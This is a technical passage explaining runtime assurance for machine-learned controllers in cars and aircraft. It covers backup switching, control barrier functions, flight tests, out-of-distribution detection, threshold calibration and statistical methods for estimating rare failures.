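At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle travels 3 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking. Allowing for a sensor error of up to 2 metres, the backup must act while at least 23.75 metres remain. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 37.5 metres and the backup must act while at least 42.5 metres remain.

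A monitor set for dry roads therefore acts too late on a wet one. It triggers 23.75 metres from the obstacle. The car travels 3 metres during the delay, and the sensor error may take off another 2, which leaves as little as 18.75 metres for a stop that needs 37.5. The car would hit the obstacle at up to 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h. Every component would have worked as designed, and the proof that the backup can always stop in time would still be valid for dry-road grip.

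### The switching rule

A monitor that waits until the car has left the recoverable set has waited too long. It has to look one step ahead, and Hobbs and colleagues give a rule that does this at every check:

1. Predict the state that the machine will be in at the next check if it carries out the learned controller's command.
2. If that state is recoverable, pass the command on.
3. If it isn't, send the backup's command.

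If the machine starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one. A command that passes the second step leads to a recoverable state by definition. The backup's command does too, because if the backup can recover from a state, it can also recover from every later state on its path. For example, a monitor that checks ten times a second finds the dry-road car at 24.5 metres. The car is still recoverable, but at its current speed it will be at 23 metres by the next check, which is too close to recover, so the backup has to brake now.

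Engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance, as in the braking formula, or have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre at each check. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, though its forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they run. It also allows the backup to be unverified software, because the monitor accepts a recovery path only after checking it. If the backup later fails to produce a new path, the machine follows the last one that passed. Hobbs and colleagues cite a design whose backup was a neural network.

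Designers also have to decide when the switch should return control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as the car is recoverable again, control may flip rapidly between the two controllers and wear out the brakes. A latched switch avoids this by waiting for a separate condition, such as a full stop or a human decision.

### Altering a command only as much as safety requires

A Simplex switch does nothing until the last moment and then applies full braking. A control barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, and for which the machine always has some command that satisfies

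d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*.

The constant γ sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. Far inside the set, where *h* is large, the condition allows almost any command, but at the edge *h* may no longer fall. At each moment, a small optimisation program finds the command closest to the learned controller's that satisfies the condition, so a command that already satisfies it passes through unchanged.

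For the car on a dry road, let *h* = *d* − 5 − *v*²/(2*a*), where 5 metres covers the delay and sensor error at speeds up to 15 m/s. If the car brakes at *b*, the distance shrinks at rate *v* while the stopping distance shrinks at rate *vb*/*a*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* + *vb*/*a*. Putting this into the condition gives

*b* ≥ *a*(1 − γ*h*/*v*).

The required braking never exceeds *a* while *h* is positive, so the brakes can always deliver it. The table gives the braking required at several distances for a car still travelling at 15 m/s.

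| Distance to obstacle | Simplex switch | Control barrier function, γ = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 38.75 m | none | none |
| 33.75 m | none | at least 2 m/s² |
| 28.75 m | none | at least 4 m/s² |
| 23.75 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

The gentler filter intervenes earlier. Raising γ to 3 delays intervention until 28.75 metres but makes the braking more abrupt. The filter also depends on the same estimate of grip as the switch. On the wet road, it would command braking of 4 m/s² at 28.75 metres, but the tyres can provide only 3 m/s². A robust version requires the condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, which would mean using the wet-road distances again.

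### A flight test on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2024 test of a filter of this family on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can also fly under AI control. The researchers believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot took the place of the learned controller and tried to break the limits.

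Their filter sends (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup's, instead of searching for the closest safe command. The backup makes a level 180-degree turn. The weight λ is close to zero far from any limit and rises to one at the edge of the recoverable set. Mixing the commands takes less computing than searching for the closest safe one, and the pilot keeps some control until the aircraft reaches that edge.

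The team flew 14 test points in five flights and reported success in all of them. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly past both. It also stayed out of a forbidden area, including during a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits at once.

The g-force limits held less well. The software never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls overshot, which the simplified model did not account for. That model treated the aircraft as a point mass and ignored wind. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the filter intervened rather far from the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the filter did not control speed.

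Even if the tests were independent and the overshoots are not counted as failures, fourteen successes in fourteen tests would show only that the success rate is above 81 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The flights are better evidence that the method works on a real jet than of how often it fails. In earlier trials of the same approach, a small quadrotor stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

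### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a much longer record, having been in service on F-16s since 2014. It prevents pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path, plus a buffer, touches the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

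In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Testers had flown 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Even if every recovery had succeeded and the trials were independent, 1,600 recoveries would only bound the failure rate at about 1 in 530. The manufacturer credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The system has been on the F-35 since 2019, and the US Navy plans to fit it to two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install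 Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

This is strong evidence that an automatic backup can save lives in ordinary service. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because a count of saves leaves out the times the system failed to act and the hours flown. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, states that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Some of the remaining 2 per cent may fall outside the system's coverage, since it must not activate during landing, aerial refuelling or very slow flight.

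The record also comes from human pilots. A pilot's loss of consciousness doesn't affect the navigation equipment or the terrain map, so the backup still has good information when the pilot fails. If a learned pilot used the same equipment, a fault in it could make the learned pilot fail and might make the backup fail at the same time.

### Why failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a learned controller creates one hazard that the backup must resolve every 1,000 hours, and the backup fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one accident per million hours. The correct calculation is

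accident rate = hazard rate × probability that the backup fails, given the hazard.

The last term equals the backup's ordinary failure rate only if the two failures are independent. If a tenth of the hazards also blind the backup, the rate becomes

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001 per hour,

or about one accident per 10,000 hours, a hundred times worse. Perfecting the backup for the other nine-tenths of hazards would improve this by less than 1 per cent. To keep the accident rate within twice the independent figure, the developer would have to make sure that no more than about one hazard in 1,000 also blinds the backup.

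A learned controller and its monitor can fail together if they share a sensor. If fog hides a lorry from the only camera, the controller doesn't brake and the monitor doesn't intervene. Sharing a computer can have the same effect. After an F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed off Taiwan in January 2026, a former instructor cautioned against blaming the system's absence. The instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS depends on data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026).

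The learned controller and its backup can fail from the same cause even if they share no sensors, computers or other parts. A wet road, for example, can make the learned controller brake late and also double the distance the backup needs to stop. Keeping the backup simple, as Sha proposes, doesn't help here, because simplicity protects against mistakes in the backup's own code.

Auto GCAS checks its supporting equipment for faults and does not activate if it finds one. This stops a faulty navigation unit from rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling it into the ground, but it also leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

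Developers therefore have to test the backup on the hazards that the learned controller creates. Showing that the backup fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of them takes about 3,000 hazards without a failure, which at one hazard per 1,000 hours means three million hours of ordinary driving. A team can produce hazards much faster in simulation or on a track. But if it picks them at random from the road instead of from the situations where the learned controller goes wrong, it measures the backup's ordinary failure rate and misses any tendency of the backup to fail in the same situations as the controller.

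### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number, F3269-21, offers runtime assurance as an alternative to evidence about how developers built a complex function. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it for uncrewed aircraft of all sizes but expects that parts of it may suit crewed ones. It sets requirements for four components:

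- an input manager, which handles the data that the other components use;
- a safety monitor;
- a switch;
- a recovery function, which is the backup controller or a human in that role.

A developer derives requirements for these components from the standard, adds them to the larger system's specification, and verifies them there. The worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

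A separate safety assessment determines how reliable each component must be. The SAE International and EUROCAE draft excludes learned functions at the two most demanding assurance levels, whereas ASTM puts the demanding requirements on components that engineers can verify conventionally. The learned part can then come from a supplier who won't release its source code, and developers can update it after certification with few changes to the approval.

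Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which applied an earlier edition, argued that any surprises remaining in a learned component will not affect safety. That follows only if the monitor's boundaries cover every dangerous surprise and its inputs remain reliable. A monitor that checks only for ground and traffic will not detect that a learned controller is heading for the wrong airport. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem, which a monitor that checks only position and speed does not address.

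Runtime assurance also adds cost, parts that can break, and openings for cyberattacks. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it when a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Needless takeovers

Needless braking can cause a crash, and people who distrust a safeguard turn it off. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots turn the system off. Its developers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, avoiding interference second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

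To define interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The results set the threshold at 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would scrape the ground. A takeover later than that is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The braking example involves the same choice. A developer could always assume a wet road. At 15 m/s, the backup would then take over at 42.5 metres, which is 1.25 seconds earlier than necessary on a dry road. At 30 m/s, the takeover distance is 83 metres on a dry road and 158 metres on a wet one, so on a dry road the backup would take over 2.5 seconds early, before many drivers would think of braking. Measuring the road's grip would avoid most of these early takeovers, but the safety argument would then depend on another sensor.

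### When there is no safe state

All these guarantees depend on an end state in which the machine can remain safely. A car can stop, but a stationary car in a motorway lane or a smoke-filled tunnel is not safe. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out. For a military drone above enemy air defences, circling may be the most dangerous choice. The enemy can also move the boundary of the recoverable set without the monitor detecting it.

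Limits can also conflict. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. Some designs have a separate backup for each danger and respond to the most urgent first, so the aircraft may avoid the ground by entering the forbidden airspace. A single integrated backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

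A vehicle can also stay safe while making its task impossible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the check beyond collisions and road edges to whether the vehicle, after a given high-level command, could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A delivery van can abandon a route that fails this check, but an ambulance or a missile-defence system may have nothing acceptable to fall back to. For these systems, stopping is itself a failure that can kill people, so the developer has to count each stop in the reliability claim.

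## Detecting conditions for which the controller was not trained

A monitor that checks position and speed can fail together with the learned controller if both rely on a trained network to estimate those values from camera images. Developers therefore also check for inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs.

Fog, dusk or a dirty lens changes how a familiar scene looks, whereas a mattress on the road adds something new to it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, explain that new content is harder to detect because the detector has to interpret the image, not just measure its brightness or contrast.

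### Rules for the operating domain

The simplest check compares the current conditions with written limits. Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested this in real flights at Cochstedt airport in Germany, using a drone in place of an air taxi (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025). A network searched camera images for people on the landing pad, represented by puppets, and the drone had to abort its landing if anyone was there. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 m/s, but the team set the network's limits at heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of the normal position. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, and faster flight can blur the image.

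The monitor also measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of disorder) and compared them with fixed limits and with the training images. Torens and colleagues concluded that such monitoring can support performance and safety. They flew over one airfield in good daylight, so the flights provide little evidence about harder conditions.

Engineers can verify rules like these by conventional methods, but the rules miss anything nobody thought to list. For example, a mattress in good light, approached at a permitted speed, passes all of them. The training data also may not match the rules. When Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 synthetic runway images from an existing dataset with the approach path they had specified, only 64 per cent fell inside it.

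### Four kinds of detector

Some detectors measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. Features are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an image. This method fails if whatever is new in the image doesn't change the features. For example, if a mattress on the road produces the same features as bare road, the distance is small and the detector raises no alarm.

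Detectors of this family can also raise many needless alarms. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) tested one that raised an alarm whenever a traffic-sign classifier's internal activity matched no pattern from training. In unchanged conditions, it raised an alarm for 4.58 per cent of images, and the classifier had misclassified the sign in 54.54 per cent of those cases. The remaining, needless alarms occurred for about 2 per cent of all images, which would be about 750 an hour at ten decisions a second.

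A second method is to check whether several models disagree. Developers train several networks on the same data from different starting values and treat a wide spread in their outputs as a warning. A version that needs less training runs one network several times with random parts switched off. But networks trained on the same images can share the same mistake, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If the training data contained no mattresses, five networks may all label a mattress "road". A single network's confidence score is also unreliable, because it is often high when the output is wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that produces better-calibrated uncertainty estimates, precise to less than a pixel, which a fault detector can use.

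Reconstruction error measures how much an image changes when an autoencoder network compresses it into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train the network on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. The error is usually an average over the whole image, so a small mattress far ahead, which fills few pixels, hardly changes it. Very plain images, such as those of thick fog, can be easy to rebuild even if the training data contained none. A related detector in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) ran fast enough to flag unusual inputs in real time on a prototype taxiing system.

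The fourth method checks predictions against what happens next. If the software predicts that a cyclist will be five metres further on in one second, the monitor can compare that with the cyclist's position a second later. It can also look for objects that vanish between frames or whose label changes from "lorry" to "bridge" and back. These checks give a warning only after a prediction has gone wrong, and they miss consistent errors, such as when a network labels the mattress as road in every frame.

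A single odd frame may be only noise, so some monitors add up evidence over time. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* uses a running total called CUSUM:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *M*ₜ₋₁ − *δ*).

Each input adds *M* − *δ* to a running total *S*, which cannot fall below zero. *M* measures how unfamiliar recent inputs are, and the allowance *δ* keeps the total near zero in ordinary conditions. The alarm sounds when *S* passes a threshold. Suppose *δ* is 1, the threshold is 5 and ordinary values of *M* are about 0.5. One stray value of 4 raises the total to 3, and it then falls back. If fog raises *M* to a steady 2.5, each input adds 1.5 to the total and the fourth sets off the alarm. At ten inputs a second this takes up to 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 6 metres. The developer has to add those 6 metres to the distance at which the backup takes over.

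None of these methods has been proven to work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes them as heuristics that correlate with perception errors, and cites a proof that in some settings no method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A network's output can be correct for an unfamiliar image and wrong for a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that developers should score a monitor on how well it discards wrong outputs. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best monitor for catching errors.

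A detector can recognise every unfamiliar input and still miss many of the network's errors and reject many of its correct outputs. In an invented example, a camera takes 10,000 images, 1,000 of them in fog, which was absent from training. The network is wrong on 100 of the foggy images and 90 of the clear ones. A perfect fog detector rejects all 1,000 foggy images and no clear ones, so it catches 100 of the 190 errors and discards 900 correct outputs.

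Dario and colleagues use three measures that correspond to these counts: safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct outputs rejected). They built a test for a runway detector from 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data. They made 15 damaged copies of each image, adding blur, fog, noise and other faults at three strengths, but left the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft unchanged. A monitor that checks only position and attitude cannot detect the damage, so any improvement on the damaged copies must come from the monitors that examine the image or the network.

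### Setting the alarm threshold

Each detector produces a score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to choose this threshold that works for any distribution of scores.

1. The developer runs the detector on *n* familiar inputs that played no part in training, and sorts the resulting calibration scores from smallest to largest.
2. The developer chooses a limit α on the false-alarm rate.
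3. The threshold is the score at position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In use, any score above the threshold raises an alarm.

With 999 calibration scores and a limit of 1 per cent, *k* is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If a new familiar score comes from the same source as these 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 1 per cent.

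A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a 1 per cent limit on false alarms still allows 360 an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would take at least 35,999 calibration scores, and the threshold would then be the largest of them. The 1 per cent limit also applies only to the average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. For a particular set of 999 scores, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent.

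The calculation requires that the calibration scores and the new score were equally likely to have come in any order. Frames from a single drive fail this condition because each one is nearly a copy of the last, and 999 of them may contain little more information than one. Developers can instead use one score for each drive or task. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, finds the largest deviation from normal behaviour in each successful calibration run and bases its threshold on those maxima. A 1 per cent limit on false alarms then means at most one false alarm in 100 runs, on average.

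*Robot-WATCHDOG* omits the small correction for the size of the calibration set, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate. With 50 calibration runs and a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent, for example, the corrected threshold is the 49th smallest score. Without the correction, it might be the 48th, and the false-alarm rate would be 3 in 51, or 5.9 per cent.

The guarantee of a 1 per cent false-alarm rate applies only to familiar inputs. A detector that ignored the image and output random numbers would meet it, while also raising an alarm on only 1 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, such as images of mattresses. Testers therefore have to measure detection separately, on examples of the conditions the detector is meant to find.

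The guarantee also stops holding when conditions drift. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and lower autumn sunlight raises all of them by one standard deviation. The false-alarm rate then rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, or about 3,300 false alarms an hour, even if the controller drives as well as before. Recalibrating on autumn data would restore the 1 per cent limit, but if the controller has become worse, it would also suppress a correct warning.

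### Taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues used conformal prediction the other way round, to limit missed alarms. For this they needed examples of the network failing. If *m* is the number of recorded failures, their method gives

probability of a missed alarm ≤ δ + 1/(*m* + 1) + *D*,

where δ is a limit that the developer chooses and *D*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the failures in use differ from the recorded ones. With 99 recorded failures and δ at 4 per cent, the bound is 5 per cent if *D* is zero. If a new kind of weather makes *D* 0.2, it rises to 25 per cent. No one can put a tight limit on *D* in advance without making further assumptions.

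The method was tested in a photorealistic flight simulator, on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. It had been trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and was then exposed to rain, snow and darkness. In each of 20 demonstration runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway.

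The monitor ordered the aircraft to brake when an autoencoder's reconstruction error was too high. A heading error of more than 7 degrees or a position error of more than 1.3 metres counted as a failure. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The share of failures that went undetected stayed within the chosen limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even when the limit was 5 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended off the runway.

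These are good results for so little calibration data. However, *D* was zero because the test and calibration weather came from the same random generator, and it may not be zero at a real airport.

For its 2020 taxiing demonstration, Collins Aerospace deliberately trained a network on morning images only and ran it at four in the afternoon. The safety monitor made its own estimate of the aircraft's position using GPS, conventional image processing that looks for the centre line, or inertial sensors if neither was available. It could order the aircraft to slow down as well as to stop, which shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate. A detector of unfamiliar inputs only helped decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or stopping. The safety of this design therefore depends much more on separate sensors than on recognising unfamiliar images.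 The presentation gives no rates of missed or needless stops. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that a Boeing team in the same US defence research programme also ran its monitoring in a flight simulator.

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, recommend assessing how well the whole robot copes with unfamiliar conditions, not just the network. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) took this approach with a taxiing aircraft. The researchers simulated three runways, each at 9 am and 9 pm and under clear and cloudy skies. For each of the 12 combinations, they calculated the starting positions from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, then trained a detector to recognise images from those positions. The detector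 learned, for example, that a view that led to failure by day could be harmless at night, when runway lights helped the controller.

A detector that is itself a trained network can, like the controller, fail in conditions for which it was not trained. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), yellow lines on a new runway caused the controller to fail. The detector predicted these failures poorly because none of its training runways had yellow lines.

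### Scoring a monitor from field logs

Once the machine is in use, developers can score the monitor on conditions that they did not choose. Salako and Muhammad describe how to do this for a monitor that either allows or blocks each action that a self-driving car proposes. The developer first logs every decision, with the software version, the sensor data and the driving conditions. A reviewer then decides whether the monitor should have intervened, using a rule that was fixed beforehand and does not depend on the monitor's score. A needless intervention is a false alarm, and a failure to intervene when needed is a missed alarm. An earlier large US trial of connected cars recorded vehicle data ten times a second with matching video, and analysts later sorted its alerts into valid, false and missed ones.

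When the monitor allows an action, the reviewer can usually see from the rest of the recording whether that was right, but after an intervention, the reviewer has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In a hypothetical case, the monitor intervenes when the car is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 m/s, and the reconstruction shows that the car would have been safe anyway. In simulation, analysts can record drives without the monitor and replay them with it switched on. On public roads, they can simulate the path the car would have taken, but they also have to model how other drivers would have reacted.

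Salako and Muhammad give a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, all in similar conditions, with two false alarms and two missed alarms, which is an accuracy of 99.992 per cent. At ten decisions a second, however, the two false alarms occurred within only 83 minutes. The accuracy figure also mostly counts decisions made when nothing was wrong. If only 20 of the decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 10 per cent of them. A useful report therefore gives false alarms per hour and missed alarms as a share of the occasions that called for an intervention.

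### When the log omits the type of failure

Many logs would record only that four failures occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that treating them all alike, which an assessor might think cautious, can give a far too optimistic result, even with conservative Bayesian inference and its worst-case prior.

To apply their formulas to the 50,000-decision log, suppose that an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the monitor errs at most once in 10,000 decisions, and certain that no monitor could make either type of error less often than once in 200,000 decisions. The assessor wants to support the claim that the monitor errs at most three times in 10,000.

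| What the log records | Lowest confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Four failures, types unknown | 96 per cent |
| Two false alarms and two missed alarms | 96 per cent |
| Three of one type and one of the other | 73 per cent |
| Four of one type and none of the other | 2 per cent |

If the failures were two missed alarms and two false alarms, leaving their types out of the log does no harm. But if all four were missed alarms, the assessor, not knowing the types, would report 96 per cent confidence when the full record supports only 2 per cent. The assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that almost never misses a hazard and makes nearly all its errors by braking needlessly. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to produce four missed alarms and no false ones, so that record is strong evidence that the monitor is a bad one.

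Unless the assessor assumes a minimum rate for each type of error, they cannot exclude the possibility that a good monitor never misses a hazard. A single missed alarm then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. Evidence from similar monitors can justify a minimum for each type. If the log does not record the type of each error, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible split of the errors between types and using the lowest figure, which in this example is 2 per cent.

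After even one failure, an assessor who distinguishes between types of error can need far more evidence than one who does not. In one scenario, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows the type of error, and has a minimum rate for each type, needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who ignores the types would require about a thousandth of that. If there are no failures, the two methods give the same result.

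These low figures come from worst-case beliefs, and an assessor who can justify a more detailed prior may reach higher figures. The claim also counts false alarms and missed alarms together, although a collision does far more harm than a needless stop, so it is not directly a claim about accidents. The formulas assume that every label is correct. If the log showed two failures of each type but the reviewer had overlooked a third missed alarm, the correct figure would be about 40 per cent instead of 96 per cent.

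## Moving from simulation to supervised field trials

A car may encounter a mattress on the road at dusk only once in several years, but a simulator can generate thousands of such encounters in a night. Testers use simulation to find the few situations worth reproducing in the field, where each run costs more and can hurt someone.

Engineers can also replace the simulated parts with real ones gradually. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes software-in-the-loop tests, which run the driving software in an artificial world; hardware-in-the-loop tests, which add real components such as the car's computer; and vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which put a real car among virtual traffic. A simulator with harder conditions than reality produces false alarms that waste engineers' time, but one with easier conditions is worse because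 it produces false confidence, which leaves engineers with no reason to look further.

### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

The plain method is to draw conditions at random from the operational profile and count failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, then *N* runs produce about *Np* failures, and the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(*Np*). An error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, which means 100 million runs if the controller fails once in a million.

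Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of condition *x* in ordinary use and *g*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the controller fails in that condition and 0 if it doesn't. Then

*p* = Σ *f*(*x*) *I*(*x*) = Σ *g*(*x*) × [*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*).

The second sum is an average over runs drawn from *g*, in which each failure counts with a weight *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). Testers can estimate it from *N* altered runs as

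*p* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) *I*(*xᵢ*).

Suppose the altered sampling makes the one-in-a-million failure occur once in 100 runs, and every failure has the same weight. That weight is 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0001. Getting the 100 failures needed for a 10 per cent error then takes about 10,000 runs, 99.99 per cent fewer than without the altered sampling. The estimated failure probability is 100 × 0.0001/10,000, or one in a million.

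Equal weights are ideal. If they vary, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of about 1 + *c*², where *c* is the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their mean. The bigger danger is that the altered sampling may almost never produce some type of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), which tests its method on simulated racing cars and aircraft, warns that importance sampling can fail in this way. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls the problem under-coverage.

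For example, suppose half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from mattresses at dusk and half from lorries in fog. The testers know only about mattresses, so they make those failures occur once in 100 runs but leave lorry failures at their ordinary rate of one in two million. In 10,000 runs, they have a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing no lorry failure, in which case they will estimate about half the true rate. If a lorry failure does occur, its weight is 1, and that one run raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The more likely low estimate is misleading because it is based on about 100 failures with equal weights, which makes it look precise.

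### Searching for the most likely failure

Before testers can alter the sampling sensibly, they need to know how the controller fails. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out in detail, trains a second program to cause failures. At each step of a simulated run, this program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another driver's swerve, and receives a score:

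- during the run, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so that unlikely disturbances cost more;
- at the end, a large reward if the system has failed;
- if it hasn't failed, a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed failing.

The miss distance guides the search towards failure before it has found any. The logarithms steer it towards plausible failures, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001 and score −6.9. Two with probabilities of 0.5 and one of 0.001 have a joint probability of 0.00025 and score −8.3. If both sequences cause a crash, the first ranks higher. Without the logarithms, the search would mostly find unavoidable crashes, such as an oncoming car swerving into the lane at the last moment.

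Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They searched 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations each, and found near mid-air collisions, defined as approaches within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. Other failures happened only when the simulated pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, which real pilots do not normally do.

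The search gives testers a list of specific situations to fix or try in the field. The 18 per cent is not a collision rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then looked for the worst outcomes. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. A variant of the method runs two versions of a system side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails, which is useful after retraining.

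### When scenario testing can stop

Car developers usually divide the operating domain into types of scenario, such as a car cutting in on a wet motorway, and test examples of each. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) argues that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop testing. Developers often stop once they have covered every type, but the types depend on arbitrary choices, such as where one speed band ends and the next begins. Complete coverage also doesn't show how often the car will crash.

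Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer either. The paper cites an old study of large IBM systems, which found that more than 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of those might help less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

The paper's model also shows that scenario testing can be better or worse than random driving at finding a fault. Suppose a fault affects one in 10,000 ordinary driving situations, all of one type, and testers can do 10,000 runs. Random sampling has a 63 per cent chance of finding the fault. The testers could instead divide the runs equally among 100 types of scenario.

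| Share of driving made up by the faulty type | Chance that one run of this type shows the fault | Chance of finding it in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 10 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 10 per cent |

Dividing tests equally among scenario types works well for finding faults in rare situations, but badly for finding faults that occur only occasionally in common ones. Developers can still estimate the remaining risk from the failure rate in each type, but they also need the operational profile, which a list of scenarios doesn't contain. The criticism is convincing for safety claims, but it isn't a reason to stop using scenarios to look for faults.

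### Checking the simulator against field runs

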